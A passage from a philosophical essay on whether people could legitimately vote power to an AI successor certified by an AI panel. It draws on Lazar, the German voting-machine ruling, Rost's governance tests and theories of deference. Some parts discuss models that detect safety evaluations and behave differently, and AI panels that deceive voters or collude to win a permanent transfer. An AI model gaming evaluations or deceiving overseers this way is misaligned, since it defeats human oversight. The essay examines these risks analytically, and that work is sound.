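A revocable handover could also become a succession over time. Suppose each generation can dismiss the successor and has the skills to manage without it, but chooses to keep it, while people freely have fewer children until, after many centuries, the last of them die and leave everything to the successor. It would then have taken over from humanity completely, but no generation would have given away the next one's choices, so the transfer would be closer to an inheritance than an abdication. It would be legitimate only if the successor had not steered people towards having fewer children or lulled them into renewing its power, and people could not rely on the original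 certificate as evidence of that.

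## What citizens must be able to check for themselves

People can't make good use of a right to dismiss the successor unless they can tell when to use it. Before the vote, they would also need to know that the panel and the organisers were entitled to their roles. They could check some of this without understanding the panel's reasoning, but theories of legitimacy disagree about how much they must be able to check.

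### Why authorization has to be public

Lazar introduces his publicity requirement by imagining a secretive state that uses its power only for good ends. Its citizens cannot find out who makes the decisions or what rules they follow in making them. He thinks it is almost true by definition that such a state could not be legitimate or have proper authority. People who care only about results would disagree, so he also argues for the requirement from the nature of authorization.

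Since he thinks authorization works much as consent does, he argues that it needs the features that make consent effective:

1. Consent has to be informed. A community that lets someone exercise power in secret is like a person who agrees to something without knowing what it is.
2. Consent has to be public. Suppose you go abroad and lend a friend your car. Your neighbour sees him about to drive off and, as far as she can tell, has good reason to stop him. Your friend needs some way to show that you agreed, such as having the keys.
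3. People can withdraw consent. A community can't effectively take back power, though, if it doesn't know who holds it.

When officials are authorized in secret, their orders can also lack the force that authorization is meant to give them. In Lazar's example, a town decides to appoint a hundred special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. If she had authority, her order would give you some reason to obey and passers-by a reason not to interfere. But she can't show that she has it, and nobody else can confirm it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

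This example supports only part of a critic's case against the handover. Suppose instead that the town appoints its constables at a public meeting, and gives them badges, because an oracle that nobody can check has named them the best people for the job. The town may have been foolish, but everyone knows whom it appointed, so its attempt to give them authority hasn't failed in the same way. The test case resembles this version, since everyone can see that seventy per cent voted for the successor, but not whether the panel was right.

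Lazar's example of a man who lives by horoscopes is closer to the test case, because the man knows whose advice he is following. Like him, a community that doesn't know why its representatives act as they do can't endorse their reasons, and to that extent it doesn't govern itself. No community understands everything that happens to it, and the claim is only that a community that chooses to rely on an opaque process governs itself less than it could have.

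Even if the panel is reliable and the man with the horoscopes is just lucky, reliability alone would not make the voters self-governing. A pilot who trusts her altimeter in fog governs herself, even if she couldn't explain how it works, because she has chosen where to fly and the altimeter only helps her get there. The voters would be relying on the panel to tell them who should choose all of humanity's goals from then on.

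### What a reasonably competent citizen needs to know

Lazar asks only that any reasonably competent member of the community be able to determine whether people exercise power legitimately and with proper authority. He doesn't think this requires a technical account of how an AI model works, and it would be absurd to require every voter to understand every detail of every system that governs her. Citizens must be able to get explanations on request, but they needn't receive one for every decision. On some matters, their elected representatives can receive explanations on their behalf. For example, a military should explain its AI-assisted plans to the civilians who oversee it, but it shouldn't publish them, because its enemies could read them.

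His own examples show how much people can learn without technical knowledge. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it judged to have been overpaid benefits. A class action revealed that the system had improperly averaged people's incomes. Citizens can also ask what evidence a system used, which people were responsible for its decision, whether a small change to the data would reverse it, and whether it would change if an irrelevant detail such as a person's race were different. They can demand an audit trail that leads from the decision back to someone the community authorized to make it.

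People could apply most of these checks to the certificate. They could find out who built the verifiers, who chose them, and what the organisers asked them to certify. They could also submit the same system twice under different names, or two systems that differed only in some irrelevant respect, and see whether the verdicts matched. None of this would prove that the successor was conscious, but people could easily catch a panel that gave different verdicts on identical systems.

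On a strict reading, the publicity requirement covers only how people use power and whether they have the right to it. Lazar treats the goodness of their ends as a separate matter. The certificate is mostly about ends, so the requirement does not cover whether it is true, and people could perhaps meet the requirement without being able to read the certificate.

That reading is hard to maintain if voters mean to give power only to a conscious successor with good values, as most probably would. People then can't tell whether this system has authority unless they can tell whether it is conscious and has good values.

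Lazar also thinks people need some access to the reasons of those who act in their name, because they share responsibility for what others do with their authority. He wants the value judgments behind a system on the public record, where people can object to them. The successor would act in humanity's name forever, and when people voted, they would know its values mainly from the panel's description.

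### Reasons, debate and visible equality

Other philosophers reach requirements similar to Lazar's from different starting points, so the general idea is harder to dismiss as peculiar to his theory. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when exercised under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The public reasons he requires must therefore be accessible to all of them.

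The main reason for the handover might pass this test, since anybody can understand the claim that a successor would be wise and kind. People can't follow the evidence for that claim, but Rawls let citizens appeal to the uncontroversial conclusions of science, and few people can follow the evidence for those either. A follower of Rawls could reply that anyone who trains as a biologist can examine the evidence for a vaccine, while no amount of training would let a person examine the AI's certificate.

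Rawls's test is easier to meet than Lazar's in another way. As Lazar reads him, Rawls asks only whether a coercive act is *justifiable* to citizens. Suppose the panel reaches its verdict by a method nobody can follow, then finds a separate, sound argument for the verdict that people can follow. That could be enough for Rawls. Lazar would still want to know how the panel reached its verdict, because a good argument for a decision doesn't show that anyone made it in the right way.

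Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with where laws come from. According to the same summary, he holds that legitimate law must be traceable to communication among free and equal citizens. The vote could meet this condition if people argued about it freely for several years, even though none of them could follow the panel. The successor's later laws would have a much weaker claim to legitimacy. If it changed the rules on inheritance three centuries after the vote, the only human debate behind the new rules would be the one about whether to have a successor.

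*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that a superintelligent ruler fails Habermas's test because it takes no part in human communication. This seems hasty for the test case, because a conscious successor could answer people's objections and sometimes change its mind, which is more than many human politicians do. It would still fail the test when it could not express its decisive reasons to people, since nobody could respond to them.

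The panel also couldn't replace the debate by predicting how it would end. Revel and Pénigaud discuss Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. They think AI summaries of what people want should work like a compass, which helps a community find its way but doesn't choose the route. They also think people must be able to recognise themselves in any picture of their collective will. Voters could check this by reading the panel's account of humanity's values and asking whether it included their own. This check is fairly weak, though, because people may also recognise themselves in a flattering but inaccurate account.

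Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. If the successor allocated housing by a method that gave everyone's interests equal weight but that nobody could follow, a family that got a damp flat couldn't tell whether the system had considered its interests equally or ignored them. On Christiano's view, this is a defect even though the allocation was fair. An election avoids it because everyone can see that each person gets one vote.

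Lazar makes an even stronger claim, that if you cannot tell whether you are being treated as an equal, then you aren't. But a patient in a blinded drug trial can't tell whether she has received the drug or the placebo, and this doesn't make her anyone's inferior. She knows that the researchers assigned treatments at random and applied the same rule to everybody. So it seems enough that people can check the rule, even if they can't check each result. The housing system would be much less objectionable if it used a lottery.

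People probably can't always find such a rule. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that public bodies' growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of their decisions, modelling his argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. He fears we may create a system of government that gets good results and even follows good procedures, but that people can't control or understand. He thinks resisting the algorithms would be morally undesirable and that it would be hard to accommodate them satisfactorily.

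Lazar is more hopeful, because he believes institutions could already provide the explanations he asks for. His optimism is reasonable when people wrote the rules and a machine applies them, as with Robodebt, but less so for the panel, which may have developed a standard for good values that it can't put into human terms. If it has, voters would face Danaher's dilemma again and have to either give up the benefits of the successor or accept a standard they couldn't examine.

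### The German voting machines

In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide how much citizens must be able to check when power changes hands. The case concerned the 2005 election to the German parliament, the Bundestag, in which about two million people in five states voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Each machine stored the votes only electronically, counted them at the end of the day, and could print the totals.

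Experts at Germany's national institute for measurement, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, had examined samples of these machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. But the ministry refused to publish the test reports, saying they contained Nedap's company secrets. Two voters challenged the election. The Bundestag rejected their objections in 2006, partly because it thought people could presume that a machine worked if it had passed a special examination. The voters then went to the Court.

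Nobody showed that a machine had miscounted. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, reported that in tests of a similar Dutch model, a person with a little technical knowledge and brief training could replace one of its storage chips in less than five minutes. The ministry replied that people can also manipulate paper ballots, and that letting anyone verify every technical detail would stretch the principle of public elections too far.

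The Federal Constitutional Court agreed with the two voters that using these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that all essential steps of an election must be open to public examination unless other constitutional interests justify an exception. When an election uses voting machines, citizens must be able to reliably check the essential steps in voting and counting without expert knowledge. The judges reasoned that an election transfers power from the people to their representatives and is the first link in a chain that gives every other public body its legitimacy. They also held that elections in a republic concern all citizens, so monitoring them is the citizens' task too.

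None of the existing safeguards met this standard. The display showed a voter that the machine had registered her vote, but not what it had recorded. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, which would reveal a missing vote but not one that the machine had moved to another party. A recount would have read the same electronic records again and repeated any mistake in them.

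More expertise would not have solved the problem either. The Federal Constitutional Court said that only specialists could evaluate technical tests, and that these took place long before election day. Publishing the reports and the source code would therefore do little to help citizens check for themselves. Secure storage, official samples and criminal penalties, even combined, could not make up for citizens' inability to do so. The judges also worried that one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas tampering with paper ballots takes a lot of work and risks discovery.

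The ruling still allowed voting machines, such as ones that print each vote on paper for the voter to check and officials to keep for a recount. Postal voting is harder for the public to monitor, but the Court accepted it because it allows more people to take part. It found no comparable justification for the Nedap machines. The constitution doesn't require a quick result, and a machine with a paper record would prevent counting errors just as well.

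Even so, the judges let the 2005 result stand. They saw no sign of errors or manipulation, so they thought the machines had affected the make-up of parliament marginally at most. The authorities had also not broken the constitution on purpose, because the law had been unclear at the time.

### How far the comparison goes

If people doubted the certificate and asked a second panel of the same design to review it, they would be doing the equivalent of recounting votes on the machine whose count was in doubt. The two panels could share a flaw, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that the certificate was correct. The same flaw could also affect every other certificate issued by panels of this design.

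A Nedap machine could print a checksum, a short string calculated from its software, to show that it was running the approved version. One of the two voters also pointed out that the software itself calculated the checksum, so a manipulated program could print the expected string. Similarly, people shouldn't rely on the panel or the successor to confirm that the system about to receive power is the one the panel examined. They could confirm this themselves by calculating a checksum for each with a short, separate program that thousands of programmers had read, and comparing the two.

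The comparison is weaker for the certificate's content. The German rule covers how officials record and count votes, not why people vote as they do. A German can choose a party because of an economic forecast she doesn't understand, and her vote still counts. If the organisers of the test-case vote used paper ballots and counted them in public, they would fully satisfy the rule.

The rule would cover the certificate only if the certificate, like a vote count, determined who received power. Suppose voters approved a law that gave power to whichever system the panel certified next. The panel would then choose the ruler, and that choice would be an essential step in the transfer. In the test case, the voters choose a system that the panel has already certified, so the certificate is more like the forecast. However, the Federal Constitutional Court wanted citizens to be able to convince themselves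 that power had gone where they intended. If they meant to give it to a conscious being with good values, a public count could not show them that they had.

The judges also had an easy alternative, since paper ballots work. Nobody knows of an equivalent for consciousness. A defender of the handover could argue that a check nobody can carry out should be waived, as public monitoring is for postal votes. But that exception lets more people take part in elections, while a permanent handover would end elections that decide anything important. And just as Germany could return to paper, people could delay the handover to see whether anyone develops a better check.

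We should also be careful about applying the Court's leniency to a handover. The Court let parliament stay in place despite a flawed procedure, and Germans elected a new one six months later. If people found a similar flaw in the handover vote ten years after the transfer, they would have no later election in which to choose again, even if there were no sign that the flaw had changed the result.

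### Rost's six tests

The German judges assumed that specialists could understand the machines even if voters couldn't. Tony Rost, the author of *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens when nobody can. He argues that theories of government have always taken "cognitive comparability" for granted, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. To test this, he considers a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. People can override it and must renew its mandate regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. He judges this arrangement on six dimensions:

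| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | The ruler explains its conduct and faces consequences | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the ruler or shut it down | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest the ruler's power | Structural failure that needs new theory |
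| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can use it effectively | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | One failure doesn't bring down the whole system | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would appear in any version of the arrangement. Four of the six are structural. He thinks institutional design could help with two of them. Several AI systems could check one another, so that a fault in one would not be a disaster, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits on the AI's mandate. Those limits would be under constant pressure, because a parliament would have a reason to give the AI more to do each time it did well.

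Rost thinks we lack even an adequate theory for legitimacy and non-domination. His argument depends on distinguishing opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to read it, and researchers may one day build those tools. It is incomprehensible if people could read all of it and still not follow it. A two-hundred-page judicial opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader could understand it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. Rost accepts that if the reasoning turns out to be only opaque, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem. The test case rules out that possibility, because the panel has published everything and still nobody can follow it.

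The handover would do worse than Rost's example on several dimensions. The AI in his example has a narrow mandate that people can revoke, whereas the successor would have unlimited and permanent power. The handover would fail on corrigibility however good the technology became, because it would leave people no right to correct the successor.

An obvious objection is that Rost's test is unfair, because he takes his standards from democratic theory and applies them to a ruler that is bound to fail them, since he defines it as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish better human institutions from worse ones, but not that an incomprehensible ruler could ever meet them. Rost's other reply, that when the AI fails a test we should ask whether the fault lies with the AI or with the test,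 is more convincing. He accepts that a future theory might base legitimacy on something other than public reason.

Existing institutions provide some evidence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements on the same dimensions. The arrangements included sentencing algorithms in American courts, medical device regulation, and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy and non-domination were the most consistently strained dimensions. Rost presents this pattern as a hypothesis. The ratings are one person's judgments, and the most capable AI systems also had the weakest oversight institutions, so he can't say whether capability or weak institutions caused the strain.

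The same paper gives a more practical reason to doubt that publishing everything would be enough. Rost cites research in which advanced AI models could detect safety evaluations with close to 80 per cent accuracy, and says that such models change their behaviour when they detect one. An inspector could therefore have full access to a system and still not know what it would do after the inspection. Voters who tested the panel would have the same problem if it could detect their tests.

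### Courts and central banks

If legitimacy requires citizens to follow their rulers' reasoning, many institutions that people accept seem to be illegitimate. Few citizens could explain why a central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point, and fewer still read their constitutional court's opinions. An AI that nobody understood might seem to differ from these institutions only in degree.

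Rost answers that other people can follow a central bank's decisions and act on what they find. Central banks publish minutes, and their governors testify before legislatures that employ their own economists. Everyone can see whether inflation is close to its target, and politicians can replace a governor when the term ends. These checks work independently, so if a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and politicians can still appoint a new one. Rost argues that the checks would fail together for a superintelligent ruler, because each relies on overseers who can judge the ruler's performance for themselves.

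That is only partly true of the central bank. People don't need to understand monetary theory to notice that prices have doubled, and a legislature doesn't need to understand it to dismiss the person in charge. Suppose an AI set interest rates to keep inflation at 2 per cent, using a method nobody could follow. If inflation reached 9 per cent, people could see this and replace the AI without understanding its method. They might miss subtler harms, and a very capable system might meet the target in ways that defeated the target's purpose. Rost himself suggests that people might limit an AI's authority to areas where they can judge its results.

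The certificate doesn't belong in such an area, because consciousness has no equivalent of a price index against which people could check the panel's verdicts. In this respect the panel is more like a constitutional court, since nobody has an independent measure of whether judges have read a constitution correctly. Courts instead give reasons, which other people attack. The losing side's lawyers look for mistakes, judges write dissents, and scholars may argue for decades that a famous case was wrong. If a court published its opinions in a language only its judges could learn, people would be right to treat it as an oracle, because nobody else could check its reasoning.

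Juries often decide whether someone goes to prison without giving reasons, but the public can usually attend the trial and hear the same evidence, and any citizen might serve on the next jury. People can therefore accept a body that doesn't explain itself if they can see what it saw and know what sort of people are on it. Citizens could not see what the panel saw or know what sort of members it has.

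The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a small version of this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and whose owner keeps its workings secret. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores only with written warnings about the program's limits, and did not allow the scores to determine a sentence. The certificate in the test case is also formally advisory, because the voters make the decision. But a judge can weigh a COMPAS score against the defendant's record and her own experience, while the voters have nothing comparable to weigh against the panel's conclusion.

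Courts and central banks also differ from the successor in a handover because they have an authority above them. A citizen who can't evaluate the central bank can leave the job to parliament, because she can check how parliament got its power. Elections let citizens delegate the rest of the checking, which helps explain why the Federal Constitutional Court was so strict about voting machines even though Germany has many expert bodies whose work most citizens can't follow. A permanent handover would put the successor above every body that could check it on citizens' behalf, so what citizens could check for themselves on the day of the vote would matter more than it does for any court or central bank.

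### Explanations that convince but can't be checked

The panel might try to solve the problem with a clear, friendly twenty-page booklet explaining why the successor is conscious and good. Even if ninety per cent of readers said they understood it and found it convincing, nobody could tell whether it accurately represented the panel's real reasoning.

The booklet would not satisfy Lazar's requirement. He defines an explanation as information that lets its audience reach a *justified* understanding, and says the feeling of understanding is not enough. His example is followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, who no doubt think they understand American politics.

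The readers' confidence would be evidence for the certificate only if they would have been less confident in a booklet that defended a false one. Suppose a voter initially thinks the certificate has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the panel can convince 90 per cent of readers whether the panel is right or wrong, then learning that 90 per cent are convinced should leave her estimate at 50 per cent. Now suppose human critics can find faults in false booklets, so that only 30 per cent of false ones convince most of their readers, compared with 90 per cent of true ones. Learning that this booklet had convinced most readers should then raise her estimate to 75 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). The strength of the evidence depends on how well people can tell good booklets from bad ones, and better writing could make that harder.

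People accept simplified explanations from human experts. A leaflet that compares a vaccine to a training exercise for the immune system leaves out nearly all the science. Most patients can't tell whether the comparison is fair, but immunologists can, and they would complain if it were seriously misleading. In the test case, no human could compare the booklet with the full reasoning. An AI could vouch for the booklet, but that would only give voters another claim to check.

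An institution can show which procedures it followed, what evidence it considered and who made the decision without revealing anybody's private motives. This is why Lazar thinks it misses the point to object that human officials are no better, since they often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lazar also finds that view of people too gloomy. Part of the booklet could give the same kind of information. If it said that the panel had tested the successor on 4,000 cases, and that two of the nine verifiers had at first disagreed, people could compare these claims with logs that human officials had kept.

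The booklet could also include predictions, such as how the successor would respond if an official ordered it to falsify a census. People could then test these predictions themselves. A false prediction would count against the panel, although a correct one would count less in its favor if the successor could tell it was being tested.

The organisers could test the booklets before the vote. They could build some AI systems with serious hidden flaws, ask the panel to write the most convincing case it could for each, and mix these booklets with honest ones about sound systems. If readers and their chosen critics couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the organisers would have good reason to leave the booklet out of the campaign.

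## When trust can take the place of understanding

Voters who can't check the panel's reasons can still accept its verdict because of who gives it, which philosophers call deference. Even if it is reasonable to believe the panel, a vote based on that belief may not authorize anything. Suppose a woman has every reason to trust her accountant. If she signs her tax return because he says the figures are right, the return is hers, and she is responsible for it. If he slips a deed to her house into the pile and she signs that too, her trust is just as reasonable, but she hasn't agreed to give him the house.

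### What people know through other people

People rely on others for most of what they know. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any of these, but not all of them. He argues that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Her evidence suggests that the expert has done the necessary work, but it adds nothing to the case for the claim itself.

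Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about his illness and makes his own diagnosis will usually do worse than one who believes his doctor. A patient can raise objections, but he has to let the doctor judge them, because only someone with her training can tell whether they are any good.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper was worked out. Hardwig thinks we must say either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that only the group knows it.

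The certificate differs importantly from this paper, where nobody understood the whole experiment but somebody understood each part. Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, and the chain behind the certificate ends with the AI panel. If only a group can know that the successor is conscious and good, that group has to include the verifiers.

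Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for his colleagues. He notes that these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and expose their flaws. No human can test the panel's arguments this way. A voter who suspects the panel of favouring AI systems therefore has a reason to refuse that Hardwig would recognise, and only other AI systems could show her that she is wrong.

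All this concerns belief, and Hardwig gives the expert the last word in a conversation with a layperson. But voters have the last word in an election, even on matters that other people understand better. We therefore need to know when people can rely on someone else's knowledge and still make the decision themselves.

### Votes cast on somebody else's word

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, and insurers channelled money through groups that appeared to speak for consumers. Before the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* showed only one measure ahead. Proposition 103, sponsored by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, led by 50 per cent to 34.

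Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested whether voters could manage without knowing the details of ballot measures. He asked 339 people leaving the polls in Los Angeles County what they knew about the measures and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. On every measure, support among people who knew the industry's position but few details differed by less than 2.5 percentage points from support among people who knew both. People who knew neither differed from those who knew both by 8 to 49 points.

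His scoring made the result look neater than it was, because it gave people credit for wrong answers they had merely left blank. If blanks count for nothing and wrong answers lose points, the first difference grows to between 3 and 8 points and the second becomes 11 to 36. Knowing the industry's position still helped a great deal.

*The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, gives less reason for optimism. In 2008 they interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters about Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. They first asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, and later asked how they had voted. People who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted in line with their preferences about as often as people who knew some facts about it, but neither group did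 so more often than people who knew neither the utilities' position nor those facts.

About 36 per cent of those who favoured renewable energy voted no, while only 12.5 per cent of those who didn't favour it voted yes. This fits the theory that people vote no when a proposal confuses them, though some of those who favoured renewable energy may have thought this particular law was a bad one. If voters do treat "no" as the safe answer, they need more trust to vote yes, which seems sensible when a yes vote would be permanent.

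In British Columbia, voters could rely on people much like themselves. In 2004, the province set up a Citizens' Assembly to consider how to elect the legislature. Its 160 members, not counting the chair, were a man and a woman chosen at random from each of the 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members. They spent most of a year studying electoral systems, holding public hearings and debating. They then voted 146 to 7 to recommend a form of the single transferable vote, in which people rank the candidates and fractions of a vote can pass from one candidate to another.

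Few voters could have explained how that count worked. Even so, 57.7 per cent voted for the system in the May 2005 referendum, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. It failed because the government had required 60 per cent.

*Deliberation, Information, and Trust* (2008), by Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues, draws on a survey of voters during the campaign. People who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, and many seemed to trust it because its members were ordinary citizens. A second referendum on the same system in 2009 won only 39 per cent. Trust may have faded in the more than four years since the assembly disbanded, but both sides also had publicly funded campaigns in 2009, so fading trust may not explain the whole fall.

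In both places, voters could use what they heard to form their own judgment. A Californian could think, "The insurers want this, and what's good for them is usually bad for me." A voter in British Columbia could reasonably believe that a year of study would have led her to the assembly's conclusion, because its members had started out knowing as little as she did and had nothing obvious to gain. A voter has no such reason to think she would have agreed with the panel, since no amount of study would have put her in its position.

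Lupia calls voters competent if they make the same choice they would have made with more information. This is a standard for good choices, and someone who votes by tossing a coin can meet it by luck, so meeting it doesn't show that a voter has authorized anything. His exit poll compared well-informed voters with the others. Nobody could repeat it after a vote on the handover, because no human voters would be well informed.

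### When a listener can learn from a speaker

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when it makes sense to take someone's word. Lupia (2004), in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out a simple version. A listener has to choose between two options. A speaker, who may be lying, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She isn't sure whether he shares her interests or knows which option is better. In this model, she will act on his word only if she thinks it more likely than not that their interests agree, and thinks there is some chance that he knows the answer.

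Three outside conditions can make up for doubts about the speaker:

- Verification: somebody may expose a false statement before the listener acts on it.
- Penalties for lying: the speaker loses something if he makes a false statement.
- Costly effort: the speaker has to pay to say anything, so the fact that he speaks at all shows that the outcome matters to him.

Suppose a voter thinks the successor is as likely to be bad for her as good. She believes the panel knows which it is, and that there is an 80 per cent chance it shares her interests. If it doesn't, it will always say the opposite of the truth. In a hundred such situations, the successor would be good in fifty, and the panel would say so in forty of them. It would be bad in the other fifty, and the panel would call it good in ten of them. The panel would therefore be right in forty of the fifty cases where it says "good", so when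 she hears "good", she should be 80 per cent confident. If she thought the chance of shared interests was only 50 per cent, the panel's answer should not change her estimate.

Suppose instead that she puts the chance of shared interests at only 40 per cent, but independent checkers expose 70 per cent of lies before the vote and announce the truth. She would hear "good" in 41 of the fifty cases where the successor is good, with 20 of those reports coming from an honest panel and 21 from checkers correcting a lie. She would also hear "good" in 9 of the fifty cases where the successor is bad. On hearing "good", she could therefore be 82 per cent confident that it was true, slightly more than with the unchecked panel, which she thought 80 per cent likely to share her interests.

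Even this may not be enough. If she thinks wrongly accepting a successor would be ten times as bad as wrongly refusing one, she should vote yes only if she is more than 91 per cent confident (10 ÷ 11). An 80 per cent chance of shared interests, combined with the same checkers, would make her 94 per cent confident.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in the laboratory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Before each prediction, an adviser called heads or tails. Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he earned money when the person predicting was right or when she was wrong. The results broadly supported the model. People could learn from an adviser with doubtful interests if the experimenters added a large enough penalty for lying or a high enough chance that his call would be verified.

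The researchers also asked 1,464 people by telephone about prison spending, after telling most of them that a well-known talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it. Lupia concludes that a speaker's influence depends mainly on whether listeners think he is knowledgeable and agrees with them, and that shared ideology matters because it affects those impressions. But people choose well only if their impressions are correct. A panel that was good at seeming knowledgeable and like-minded would win votes whether or not it deserved them.

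### When only AI systems can check AI systems

The voters in the test case need to know whether the panel's interests agree with theirs. Californians could work out what insurers wanted because the profit motive is familiar. People can guess at each other's interests from their jobs, families and past behaviour. They have much less evidence about the aims of an AI system, which come from training and may not match what its makers intended. Even a panel that doesn't intend to deceive anyone might judge another AI system too generously.

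Verification could make up for this if the checkers were reliable and independent of the panel. Suppose our voter thinks each of two panels is 80 per cent likely to be right, and both call the successor good. If they judged separately, she should be about 94 per cent confident (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the second just repeated the first, she should still be at 80 per cent. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should form their own judgments, even though laypeople often have good reason to defer. If AI verifiers deferred to one another, their agreement would look more impressive but be weaker evidence.

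Human inspectors could find out whether two panels had exchanged messages or learned from the same data, but they would find it harder to detect a shared mistake that neither panel had learned from the other.

Penalties are less likely to deter a dishonest panel of AIs when it has more to gain. Suppose the panel values getting its preferred successor into power at 100, and expects that exposure before the vote would block the transfer and bring a penalty worth 50. On average, it gains by lying unless the chance of exposure is at least two-thirds. If it values the successor's power at 10,000, the chance has to be above 99.5 per cent to deter it. A permanent transfer makes the prize enormous, and nobody can punish the panel once it has happened. Penalties would therefore have to work before the vote, which would require somebody to detect the lie by then.

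Putting great effort into a case helps even less. In 2008, the utilities and their allies spent almost $30 million opposing Proposition 7, which showed how much they cared but not that they were right. Even that information was useful only because people already understood what a utility wants. An AI panel that devoted a billion hours of computing to its case might be showing dedication, or it might have computing to spare. Recommending a successor that would shut the panel down would be more impressive, but it would be a sacrifice only if the panel minded being shut down, so voters would again have to know what the panel wanted.

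The three conditions work for the parts of the process that people can observe before the vote, such as whether anyone tampered with the tests. But for the central verdict on the successor's mind and values, all three eventually depend on another AI system whose interests voters can't easily judge.

### Chains of interpreters

People might try to escape this by asking a weaker AI system, one they understand better, to explain the panel. If that system was also too advanced, a still weaker one could explain its explanation. Pesce (2026), in *Limits of Truth*, argues that each new interpreter leaves people with the same choice. If they can check its work, they can learn from it only what such checks can establish. If they can't, they have to trust it, as they had to trust the panel.

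A chain can also lose meaning. If each of five interpreters has a 95 per cent chance of passing on the essential point correctly, and nobody corrects anyone else, the point gets through all five about 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5). Later interpreters might catch some earlier mistakes, which would improve the figure, but a single dishonest one could mislead all the others. Chains may still be useful, since *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger AI models.

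Pesce's best case for checking without understanding comes from mathematics. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then spent about a decade rewriting the proof so that a computer program could check every step, and in 2014 the program accepted it. Such a checker can be small enough for people to understand, and it works equally well on a proof from an author far more intelligent than they are.

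But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes a particular statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement is the one people care about, a judgment Pesce calls discernment. Nobody can yet state "this system is conscious" as exactly as mathematicians can state the Kepler conjecture, so even a valid proof might establish a different claim.

When people can neither check nor understand a source's claims, Pesce recommends recording everything the source says, how people interpret it, what they do, what happens, and where any failure occurs. An independent adjudicator should judge the results by criteria that people set in advance. People could then trust the source because of its track record, without understanding its latest answer.

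A good record would rule out many incompetent panels, but not a dishonest one that was waiting to lie. Suppose a voter gives a 60 per cent chance that the panel is honest and competent, a 30 per cent chance that it is incompetent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is waiting to lie on the one question that matters. A thousand correct verdicts would nearly rule out incompetence. Her confidence that the panel was honest and competent would rise to about 86 per cent (60 ÷ 70), but her estimate that it was waiting to lie would also rise, to about 14 per cent, because both kinds of panel would have the same record.

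Pesce illustrates another danger with Herodotus's story of Croesus, the king of Lydia. Croesus tested seven oracles by asking what he was doing on a particular day, and Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot. He then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. The oracle was reliable and its answer was true, but Croesus misunderstood it. The voters could also misunderstand a true certificate.

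Pesce thinks Rome did better with the Sibylline Books, a collection of obscure prophecies. Officials could consult them only when the Senate ordered it, a college of interpreters debated what they meant, and the Senate decided whether to act. He admires this institution, which served Rome for most of nine hundred years. But we have no good reason to think the books could predict anything. If they couldn't, their history shows that people can follow careful procedures for centuries and still trust a worthless source. The more useful part of the example is that the Senate kept the decision for itself, so it was never bound to follow a bad prophecy.

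### The translation at Waitangi

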